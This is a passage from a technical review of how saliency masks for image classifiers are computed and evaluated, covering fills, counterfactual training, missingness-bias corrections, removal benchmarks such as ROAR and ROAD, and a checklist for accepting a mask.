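The second row is the saddle problem. Looking at the fills usually shows which explanation applies. If they contain no horse, the grey fill is the more likely cause, and a second crude fill such as blur can help confirm this.

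Removing regions together can reveal features that substitute for each other. With natural fills, removing either the horse or the saddle alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 0.72. A photograph divided into 20 patches has 190 pairs, few enough to test them all with a fast inpainter. Pham and colleagues similarly suggest that, for text, replacing whole phrases may work better than replacing single words. A large joint drop shows that the two regions carry the same information, but not which of them the classifier uses. To find that out, one can fill each region separately with content that doesn't depend on the other.

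It also helps to repeat the mask search after giving the classifier's last layer random weights, as Pham and colleagues did. If the mask still marks a region, the inpainter or the search is probably the reason. If two features, such as a horse and a saddle, sometimes occur apart, real photographs are a better test than any fill. A few dozen photographs of horses without saddles would show whether the classifier needs the saddle, without the risk of inpainting artifacts.

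## Training or adjusting the classifier to handle missing regions

A plain grey fill can't restore a masked-out horse the way an inpainter can, but it gives the classifier an image unlike anything in its training data. Natural fills address this by changing the image. Researchers have also tried changing the classifier to handle missing regions, by training it on masked inputs, leaving the region out of the network's computation, or correcting the scores afterwards. With each of these methods, the mask may explain a different classifier from the one people use.

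### Why unfamiliar inputs are a problem

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, begin by arguing that when replacing features changes a single trained model's score, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the change. They are answering a common objection, made by Sara Hooker and colleagues, that when a model does worse on altered inputs, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the lost information or the strangeness of the inputs. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but Hase and colleagues point out that it would be a different model.

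Hase and colleagues think the real problem is a mismatch between these explanations and what readers expect from them. Someone told that a word or region is "important" expects to learn how the model came to treat it as evidence during training. But if the training data contained nothing like the masked input, the model's score on it depends largely on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, and on the model prior, the assumptions its designers built in. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation socially misaligned, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's term for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

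Their example is a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to judge single words. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. Each input has only one word, so this always produces the same input, and the importance of "superb" is

$$f(\text{superb}) - f(\text{placeholder})$$

The dictionary doesn't contain the placeholder, so the sentiment training never determined its score. Two training runs could learn the same thing about "superb" and both score it 0.95, but happen to score the placeholder 0.90 and 0.20. The importance of "superb" would then be 0.05 in the first run and 0.75 in the second.

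A grey patch in a photograph raises the same problem. The argument matters when a mask is supposed to show what the classifier learned from its training photographs, but it doesn't make the explanation false.

### Counterfactual Training

Hase and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a masked copy of every input to each training batch and keeps the original label $y$:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[-\log f_y(x) - \mathbb{E}_m \log f_y(\Phi(x;m))\Big]$$

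The mask $m$ keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Masks from an explanation method would better match later use, but could require up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. When Hase and colleagues tried a limited version of this, the explanations kept changing as the model learned, and the models appeared less robust than those trained on random masks.

They tested the method on six text datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent and comprehensiveness, which is how many percentage points of confidence a model loses when the selected words are missing. Higher comprehensiveness normally means a better explanation. The explanations here come from a random search, which tries many selections and keeps the best.

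| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Counterfactual Training | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.8 | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | 74.2 | 73.8 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| FEVER | 89.7 | 89.7 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.8 | 57.4 | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 56.1 | 49.0 |
| MultiRC | 69.0 | 67.8 | 35.3 | 22.2 |

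Counterfactual Training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but made the models much more robust to missing words. When Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random from SNLI's sentence pairs, the training improved accuracy by up to 22.9 points. The method of removing words also made almost no difference to these models, whereas standard models were quite sensitive to it.

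For standard models, natural replacements generated by BERT often gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. The comparison was uneven, which weakens this evidence against natural fills. The other methods used a majority vote over ten random masks per text, while the BERT replacements used only one mask because they were slow to compute.

The explanation scores got worse with Counterfactual Training, and Hase and colleagues take this as support for their argument. A search can more easily push a standard model's confidence to 0 or 1 because the model's responses to masked inputs are partly accidental. A mask search exploits an image classifier in a similar way. On SNLI, the search found small sets of words on which the standard model was, on average, 1.5 points more confident than on the full text. With Counterfactual Training, the model was 15.4 points less confident on the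 best sets than on the full text.

Comprehensiveness may also be lower because training on texts with most of their words missing rewards a model for using every available clue, so removing a few words should hurt it less. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a real change in what the model uses. Hase and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that the training removes the influence of the seed and the prior. Comparing explanations across seeds, before and after Counterfactual Training, would test this more directly than accuracy does.

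Counterfactual Training also doesn't solve the problem of the horse and its saddle. Hase and colleagues say that an ideal model trained this way predicts from the evidence still visible. If the masks are random, its score approaches the probability of the label given the kept pixels, $p(y\mid x_K)$. An ideal inpainter gives nearly the same quantity, but averages the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels. The trained classifier would therefore learn to predict "horse" from the saddle alone, which the original classifier didn't do.

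### Missingness bias and dropping tokens

Jain and colleagues call the distortion caused by blanked-out regions missingness bias. Black patches pushed a ResNet-50 towards classes such as "maze" and "carton". Once the patches covered 25% of a photograph, the new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones, as measured by WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. The label often changed even when the patches covered the least salient parts first. Other convolutional networks behaved similarly, including one trained to resist adversarial examples, and so did ResNet-50 with other fill colours. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it.

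A convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so a removed region has to be filled with other pixel values. A vision transformer instead cuts a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers exchange information between tokens through attention, which works with any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues therefore remove a region by dropping its tokens, without filling it in.

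They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With half the tokens removed, ViT-S still spread its predictions roughly evenly over the classes. It usually kept its original label, and when it didn't, it tended to choose a related class. When they removed the people from 21,634 COCO photographs, the transformer's labels for the other objects changed less than the ResNet's. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more masked images that ResNet-50 misclassifies but transformers classify correctly after dropping tokens.

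Dropping tokens accounts for only part of this difference. ViT-S also did much better than ResNet-50 when both received black patches, and dropping the tokens improved it further.

Jain and colleagues also ran Fong and Vedaldi's mask search on ResNet-50 with a black fill and a 14 by 14 grid. Removing the patches the search marked as important changed the predicted label no faster than removing random ones. They couldn't combine this search with token dropping, because the search requires mask values between 0 and 1 and a token is either present or absent.

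Hase and colleagues' work on text suggests a way around this. Let $a_{uv}$ be the share of attention that token $u$ gives to token $v$. They multiply each share by the mask value of $v$ and rescale the results to add up to 1:

$$a'_{uv} = \frac{m_v\,a_{uv}}{\sum_w m_w\,a_{uw}}$$

When $m_v = 0$, token $v$ has no effect on the other tokens. The formula also works for intermediate values, so it provides a gradient. In principle, the same search could run on image patches. Dropping tokens rules out fill artifacts, but mask artifacts could still occur because the mask would be coarse and the positions of the remaining tokens would reveal the shape of the hole.

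Attention masking also works with much larger models. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, apply it to nine models that answer questions about images. They measure how strongly each image region and each word of the question pushes the model towards the answer it would give without the image. In such models, the image tokens come from a separate encoder, and if it has already mixed information between patches, masking a token may leave some of its content in the others.

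### Correcting the scores

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network as it is and correct its outputs. In their opening example, a classifier finds a tumour in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. Their method, MCal, takes the raw class scores $z$ that the frozen classifier gives the masked image and applies a linear map, $Wz + b$. To fit it, they mask many images at random and solve

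$$\min_{W,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,m}\Big[-\log \mathrm{softmax}_{\hat c(x)}\big(W z(\Phi(x;m)) + b\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat c(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives the complete image. The objective is convex, so gradient descent reaches an optimal correction from any starting point. Fitting takes a few seconds. Because the bias depends on how much is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate map for each level. For images, they used 16 levels, from no patches missing to 15 in 16.

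They measure bias by comparing the share of complete images that get each label, $p_c$, with the share of masked images that get it, $q_c$:

$$B = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a classifier labels half the complete scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but calls 80% of the masked ones "healthy", $B$ is about 0.19. The submitted version of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* gives these averages for vision transformers, where lower is better:

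| Images | Original | Attention masking | Retrained on masked images | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, which included text and tables as well as images. Retraining did better on the brain scans. MCal had a separate map for every level, whereas the retrained network used a single set of weights. When MCal used one map for all levels, it typically did worse than retraining.

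Attention masking hardly helped here, although dropping tokens had worked well on ImageNet. One reason may be that "healthy" is a reasonable answer when the patches hide the tumour, yet a shift towards that answer raises $B$. $B$ also doesn't depend on which image gets which label, so a classifier could score a perfect 0 while labelling the masked scans at random in the right proportions. Accuracy is therefore an important check, and Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal improved it or left it comparable at every level. After the correction, the patches that LIME ranked highest on the brain scans also preserved more of the model's confidence.

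A linear map can't recover information that is missing from the raw scores. It also learns to reproduce the classifier's mistakes, because its target for a masked image is the label the classifier gave the complete image. With many classes, it may overfit. A full map for ImageNet's 1,000 classes has 1,001,000 parameters, compared with 20 for the four classes of brain scan. For problems with many classes, Sridhar and colleagues suggest giving each class only its own scale and offset.

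Mask searches are a further difficulty for MCal because it learns from random masks, whereas an optimiser searches for exceptional ones. Whenever $W$ is invertible, any pattern that changes the differences between the raw scores can still change the corrected scores, so MCal offers no guarantee against patterns like the espresso swirls. Using a different map for each level also means that two masks of different sizes may get different scores partly because the map has changed.

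Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, make a smaller correction. Their method, ReCalX, divides the raw scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, using a separate $T$ for each level of masking. They choose $T$ so that confidence matches accuracy, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. With a zero fill, the largest calibration error fell from 0.418 to 0.013 for ResNet-50 and from 0.262 to 0.008 for a vision transformer. A single temperature fitted to complete images raised the transformer's largest error to 0.306.

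Dividing the raw scores by $T$ never changes the order of the classes. If "crossword puzzle" has a raw score of 4 and the only other class has 0, its probability is 0.98. A temperature of 4 reduces this to 0.73, but the predicted label is still "crossword puzzle". ReCalX can therefore stop a classifier from being overconfident about a wrong answer, but it can't correct the answer.

### Whether it is still the same classifier

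This objection applies most strongly to retraining. Jain and colleagues point out that a retrained network is a substitute, so findings about it may not hold for the original. The objection does not apply if people deploy the retrained network itself, as Hase and colleagues intend with Counterfactual Training. It remains serious for a network already in use, and for researchers who retrain a copy only to score explanations.

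Dropping tokens leaves the network's weights and its output for a complete photograph unchanged. The network then has to process an incomplete set of tokens, which is unusual, but it would not normally see grey patches either. Jain and colleagues also retrained ViT-S with half the tokens missing, and it responded to missing patches much as before. The original network could evidently handle missing patches already, so they see no need to replace it with a retrained one.

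Sridhar and colleagues concede that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier. It can change the predicted label, which is intended for masked images but is a problem if the explanation is supposed to describe the original classifier's decisions. ReCalX is less open to this objection because it keeps every label, but it also leaves wrong labels in place. It can still change which mask a search selects, because it applies different temperatures to masks of different sizes.

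A mask found with an altered classifier can still be a useful guess about the original classifier. To check the guess, one can cover the marked region with a plain box or a natural fill and run the original classifier on the result.

The choice of remedy also depends on access:

| Access to the classifier | Possible remedies | What the mask describes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Counterfactual Training, or retraining with patches removed | The new classifier |
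| Weights of a transformer | Dropping tokens or masking attention | The original weights on an incomplete input |
| Class scores only | MCal or ReCalX | The original with corrected scores |
| Final label only | None of these | |

Someone with training access can use any remedy that suits the architecture, and someone with only the weights can still correct the scores. For a convolutional network that nobody can retrain, correcting the scores is the only one of these options available. MCal needs example images but no labels, while ReCalX needs a few hundred labelled images. Someone who can see only the scores cannot use searches that need the network's gradient, and has to get the mask from a method such as RISE or LIME.

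## Judging a mask and what its sharpness shows

A sharp mask has a small area and a crisp edge. Natural fills often produce such masks, and they are easy to read, but sharpness does not show that a mask is right, since a neat square in an empty corner of a photograph is also sharp. Agreement with the object's outline, faithfulness to what the classifier uses, and usefulness to a reader are separate properties, and each needs its own evidence.

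A mask that outlines a polar bear perfectly is still unfaithful if the classifier detects snow. In the "chocolate sauce" picture, the mask covered the spoon and missed the jar, but it was faithful. It was also useful, because it led Fong and Vedaldi to check the training pictures. They also used their masks to compare the eyes and feet of animals in 3,558 photographs. The eyes were more salient on average than the feet in all 76 classes, though the gap was large for tigers and almost absent for bison. Readers can learn something about the classifier from this comparison even though none of the masks traces a whole animal.

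### FIDO's conflicting scores

The properties come apart in the main results for FIDO, the search that samples hard masks and fills them with an inpainter. Chang and colleagues scored it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a ResNet classifier. Lower is better in both columns:

| Box or mask | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.029 |
| Central box covering half the image | 46.9% | 0.414 |
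| Boxes drawn by people | 0.0% | 0.392 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9% | 0.433 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking network | 47.8% | 0.076 |
| FIDO, mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| FIDO, blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| FIDO, random colour | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| FIDO, Local | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| FIDO, VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| FIDO, CA-GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

Of the six fills, CA-GAN has the best saliency metric and the worst localisation error, only 2.7 points lower than that of a box around the whole image. No fill beats the central box on both measures, even though the box depends on neither the photograph nor the classifier. In Dabkowski and Gal's own 2017 results, the two measures ranked all six methods and baselines in the same order.

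Chang and colleagues give two reasons for the conflict. FIDO with CA-GAN marks few pixels, while the boxes people draw are usually large. It also marks some context outside the object.

The size of the masks probably explains most of it. If an object covers 40% of a photograph and the salient box covers 15%, the overlap is at most 0.375, so the box fails even when it lies entirely on the object. The table doesn't list box sizes, but the saliency metric allows a rough estimate. The whole image has an area of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so its score of 1.029 is the average of $-\log p$. If the classifier is equally confident about the crops, the typical box would cover about 35% of the image with CA-GAN, since $e^{-0.021-1.029}\approx 0.35$, and about 82% with the mean colour. On this estimate, CA-GAN's boxes often fail because they are too small and the mean colour's because they are too large,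 and the localisation error doesn't distinguish between the two.

The evidence that CA-GAN's masks failed mainly because they marked context is weaker. CA-GAN had the smallest share of mask area outside the labelled box, and that share should be larger if marking the surroundings were the main problem. FIDO does sometimes mark context, such as the net around the tench.

Localisation error also depends on how a soft map is converted into a box. When Fong and Vedaldi cut off each map at a fixed fraction of its range, their masks had an error of 44.0% and gradient maps 46.0%. When they set the cutoff relative to each map's average, the order reversed: the masks had an error of 43.2% and gradient maps 41.7%. Chang and colleagues tuned the cutoffs for Grad-CAM and the other heat maps on separate photographs, but used a fixed 0.5 for FIDO. Results from different papers are even harder to compare.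 Dabkowski and Gal reported an error of 36.7% for their masking network on ResNet-50, about 11 points lower than in Chang and colleagues' table.

### How a less convincing crop can win

The saliency metric avoids human boxes, but it has its own preference for small regions. Above the 5% floor, it depends only on the ratio of the crop's area to its class probability:

$$s(a,p)=\log\frac{a}{p}$$

| Crop's share of the image | Class probability | Saliency metric |
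|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.80 | −0.98 |
| 10% | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| 5% | 0.15 | −1.10 |
| 2% | 0.15 | −1.10 |

The crop with a probability of 0.3 scores better than the one with 0.8, even though the classifier may not rank the class first at 0.3. Halving the area exactly offsets halving the probability. Dabkowski and Gal interpret the score as the concentration of information in the crop, and it measures that as intended. Anyone studying what makes the classifier confident needs to see the area and the probability separately.

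The crop also discards most of the information in the mask. Two dots at opposite corners of an object produce the same rectangle as a mask over the whole object, and therefore the same score. Yet a single stray pixel can greatly worsen the score. A salient square of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image. If one distant pixel stretches the box to 150 by 150, the area rises to 45% and the metric rises by about 2.2, unless the larger crop is also more recognisable. Some of CA-GAN's advantage over the mean colour may therefore come from removing a few isolated artifacts, which is a real improvement but weak evidence about the main region.

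### Sharpness from the size penalty

The weight $\lambda$ on a mask's size can make it sharper without any change to the classifier, the photograph or the fill. Suppose that keeping each part of a photograph of a bird adds a fixed amount to the class's log-odds:

| Part | Pixels | Gain in log-odds | Gain per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2,000 | 8.0 | 0.0040 |
| Body | 6,000 | 9.0 | 0.0015 |
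| Reflection in the water | 3,000 | 2.1 | 0.0007 |

A preservation search keeps a part when its gain per pixel exceeds $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.0005 it keeps all three parts, at 0.001 it drops the reflection, and at 0.002 it keeps only the head. At 0.005 the mask is empty. The body contributes most to the score at every setting, but the sharpest non-empty mask leaves it out.

Chang and colleagues tried these four weights. They found that Fong and Vedaldi's method needed a weight about five times as high as FIDO's to produce similar-looking masks. Yet in their pixel-removal test they gave both methods a weight of 0.001 to put them "on equal footing", which probably left Fong and Vedaldi's masks less concentrated. Comparing masks of equal area, or showing each method's masks over a range of weights, would be fairer.

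### Scoring a mask with its own fill

If a test replaces the pixels marked by a deletion mask with the same fill the search used, it measures only how well the search met its own objective. If that fill was grey, swirls that work only with grey would get an excellent score, but the test would give no evidence that they work with other fills.

Kavak and Wachinger describe a subtler case in DiffIG, a recent diffusion-based method that trains a model to predict the gap between insertion and deletion scores and uses the prediction to steer its explanations. The main test of DiffIG measures the same gap. Without steering, DiffIG still reached 96% to 99% of its best score in the published results, so most of its performance came from averaging many randomised paths.

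Fong and Vedaldi's cross-fill test is a better example to follow. It simplified the masks and found that they lowered the class score with three different fills. Because the test changes both the fill and the mask's shape, a pattern that depends on the details of either should stop lowering the score.

Each mask was simplified by thresholding it at 20 different levels. Raising the threshold also enlarges the removed region, and removing enough of any photograph lowers the score, so a useful control is to move the same simplified shape to another part of the image. The score should drop much more when the shape is in its original position.

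In a second test, Fong and Vedaldi drew the tightest box around each salient region and blurred everything inside it. On average, their masks needed the smallest boxes to remove 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the original score. Using a box rules out effects from intricate outlines, but the mask search also used blur as its fill, so this result is weaker evidence than the cross-fill test.

### Randomising the network's weights

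A saliency map may look convincing even if it depends very little on the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working backwards, and recomputed the map at each stage. A map that describes what the network has learned should change as the learned weights are replaced.

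Gradient maps and Grad-CAM differed between the trained network and the random one, but Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same map for both. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no classifier.

A person judging by eye would have missed some of the changes. In maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, because both methods multiply gradients by the image or something close to it. But the rank correlation with the original map, when it took the sign of the values into account, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

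Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Guided Backprop still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Failing the test isn't always conclusive, because the outcome depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows this with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. An ordinary photograph of one large object leaves less room for the maps to differ.

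Passing the weight-randomisation test is even less conclusive for a mask. The swirls on the espresso cup exploit one network's weights, so they would probably change completely with random weights and pass easily. Randomising the weights can show that the inpainter or the photograph determined the mask, but changing the fill and the outline is the better test for artifacts.

### Removing pixels and retraining

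In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked share with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. If the ranking is good, the new network's accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced.

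A ResNet-50 trained only on complete ImageNet images had an accuracy of 76.7% on complete images, but 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were removed. Retraining on such images raised the second figure to 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with them.

Gradient maps, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all seemed to work without retraining, but under ROAR, which retrains the network after removing pixels, they did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine 15 maps from noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. This barely distinguished the methods, which suggests that retraining is a weak test for preservation masks.

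ROAR measures information in the dataset, and the new network may use different information from the original. If a mask correctly removes every horse but leaves the saddles, the new network can learn to recognise the saddles, and its accuracy won't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem of redundant features and recommend looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as more pixels are removed.

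The mask's shape can also give the class away. Rong and colleagues describe a task in which the label depends on whether an object is on the left or the right. A perfect mask removes the object, but the position of the grey hole still reveals the answer. They divide the information that remains about the class $C$ in a filled image $x'$ as follows, with $M$ for the mask and $I$ for shared information:

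$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The first term is the information in the pixel values, the second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the filled image. In the left-or-right task, the pixel values contribute 0 bits and the mask 1 bit. A grey hole is visible, so the third term is 0 and the new network can get every label right. ROAR would then give a perfect mask the worst possible score. If the fill hides the hole completely, the third term is 1 bit and the filled image contains no information about the class.

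Their replacement, ROAD (remove and debias), fills the removed pixels from their neighbours with some added noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. Retraining the network then changes the results little, so ROAD skips it and cuts computation by up to 99%. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) applies ROAD to satellite images of burnt land, but notes that it reduces some removal artifacts without eliminating every shift away from the training data.

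*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both tests are also biased towards blurrier maps, although blurring a finished map can't add any information about the classifier. In a CIFAR-10 example from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing the paper's maps raised their ROAR score to about the level of Grad-CAM and the extremal masks. The bias probably arises because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from those around them, but a solid hole removes the neighbours as well. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, so this effect may account for part of those methods' success.

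Other details of a removal test can change its outcome. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists the size of the removed patches, what replaces them, and whether the test follows the predicted class or the correct one.

### Painting in the runner-up class

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* tests a saliency map by replacing the patches it ranks highest with natural-looking content and checking for a specific change of label. Stable Diffusion repaints the top 10% to 50% of patches as the classifier's second choice for the original photograph. The map gets credit only if that class becomes the classifier's first choice, so a switch to another label, such as "jigsaw puzzle", doesn't count. When more than 50% of the patches are repainted, the diffusion model often just adds another object.

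The score is then weighted by a number between 0 and 1. To compute this weight, the same saliency method is run on the repainted image to explain the new label. The weight is the fraction of the most important pixels in that explanation that lie either in the repainted region or where the method had already marked evidence for that label.

Random maps provide a lower bound. The table shows how far each test separates the real methods from random ones on average, with higher values better:

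| How the test changes pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet, cats and dogs | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blurs them | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Uses the mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Repaints them as the runner-up | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Repainting did best on the three convolutional networks, and blur was slightly better on the transformer. This is good evidence that repainting reduces the effect of unnatural inputs. It doesn't prove that the real methods are ranked correctly, because a test that only favoured maps centred on the object would also separate the real methods from random maps.

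The weight is somewhat circular, since it depends on the method being evaluated. A method that produced the same map for every class and image would always receive the full weight of 1. The test also covers only classes that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably, which left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet-50.

In a user study, 22 people gave 656 responses to cases where this test and an older one ranked different maps higher. They overwhelmingly chose the map this test ranked higher. But they were choosing the map that best fitted the image and the label, so the study measured how plausible the maps looked. Someone unaware of the spoon shortcut would probably choose a mask on the jar of chocolate sauce. To test usefulness, researchers could show people the mask and ask them to predict the classifier's response to an edited photograph.

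### Whether explanations need generated paths

Kavak and Wachinger's study of November 2026 is the most careful recent check on whether generative models improve saliency maps. It concerns integrated gradients. On a path $\gamma$ from a reference image $x_0$ to the photograph $x_1$, the credit for pixel value $i$ is

$$\Phi_i=\int_0^1 g_i(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt,\qquad \gamma(t)=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1+\xi_t$$

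where $g_i$ is the gradient of the class score for that pixel value, $\gamma_i'$ is the rate at which the value changes along the path, and $\xi_t$ describes how far the path bends away from a straight line. The credits always add up to $f_c(x_1)-f_c(x_0)$. Changing the reference changes this total, while bending the path only moves credit from one pixel to another.

Bending the path makes no difference if the score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, but it matters when pixels interact. For $f(x)=x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now two pixel values that both go from 0 to 1, the straight path gives each half the credit. If $x_1$ finishes changing before $x_2$ starts, $x_2$ gets all the credit.

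Some generative methods take their paths from optimal transport, which pairs noise images with photographs to minimize the average squared distance between them. Kavak and Wachinger prove that the exact solution connects each pair by a straight line. Any benefit from an exact method must therefore come from its choice of references.

They then tested the parts separately on ImageNet and on collections of pet and flower photographs, using a ResNet-50 and a transformer. One generator, PixelDiT, produces fairly straight paths, and the other is an older diffusion model with more curved ones. Five of the nine measures concern faithfulness, three concern agreement with the object's location, and one checks whether the map changes with the class. Each row of the table counts 48 statistical comparisons:

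| Comparison | Generator | First better | No clear difference | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line or generated path, same reference | PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Another photograph's reference or the photograph's own | PixelDiT | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| Straight line from random noise or generated path | PixelDiT | 23 | 20 | 5 |
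| | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| 16 noise references or 16 indirect paths from one | None | 40 | 7 | 1 |

The evidence against the diffusion model's paths is strong, but for PixelDiT it is more mixed than the study's conclusion suggests. On the five faithfulness measures, PixelDiT's generated path beat the straight line in 11 of 30 comparisons and never lost. Six of those wins were on monotonicity correlation, which checks whether groups of pixels with more credit have more effect on the prediction. The straight line won mainly on sensitivity to the class. But a straight line from random noise, used in place of the whole pipeline, won 12 of the 30 faithfulness comparisons and lost 5, so PixelDiT still did not justify its extra computation.

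Averaging over 16 noise references was the best method overall. It came second to gradient times input on monotonicity correlation, and to Guided IG, which adapts its path to the gradients, on one location measure. It needs no generator, but it uses about 16 times as many classifier gradients as a single path.

The faithfulness tests also replaced pixels with the dataset's mean colour, so they measured how well natural paths predicted responses to unnatural images. This probably favours noise references over black ones. In a linear model with pixel values from −1 to 1, averaging over the noise gives a pixel credit of $w(x-0)$, while replacing the pixel with the mean colour changes the score by $w(x-\mu)$. ImageNet's mean colour is between −0.03 and −0.19, much closer to 0 than to black, which is −1. The bias can't easily explain the wins over the generated paths, because those paths also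 start from noise.

The study gives a clear example of good localisation without faithfulness. On ResNet-50, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM, put its highest point on the object 91% of the time, more often than any other method tested. But its faithfulness correlation was about zero, and its maps for different classes were very similar. Kavak and Wachinger leave open whether generative models help when an explanation needs a realistic change to an image's content, as it does in a mask search.

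### A checklist for accepting a mask

The checks below start with the one that is easiest to run. A mask that fails any of the first five should not count as an explanation of the classifier's normal behaviour until someone has found out why it failed.

1. Write down the purpose, the objective, the fill and the size penalty. Record the class score before and after the edit, along with the mask's area, and keep these figures separate.
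2. Look at the filled image. If the inpainter has redrawn the object or added another one, repeat the test with a larger hole or a different fill.
3. Run the search again with other random seeds and with $\lambda$ at half and double its value. The central region should remain, even if its edge moves.
4. Replace the mask with a plain box or a smoothed outline, then move the same shape elsewhere in the photograph. The effect should survive the simpler outline and mostly disappear after the move.
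5. Apply the finished mask with at least two fills that the search did not use, including one that ignores the surroundings. If the results disagree, inspect the fills before deciding whether the cause is an artifact or restored evidence.
6. Randomise the network's weights and repeat the search, then search for a different class with the original weights. A mask that stays the same in both cases probably describes the photograph or the inpainter.
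7. When choosing between methods, compare masks of equal area and include random, central-box and blurred versions as controls. Use ROAD or another removal test with a fill that none of the methods optimised.
8. Turn the mask into a prediction about photographs that played no part in the search, such as "the score will fall if the spoon is missing". Test it on real photographs where possible, and accept the explanation only as far as the prediction holds.
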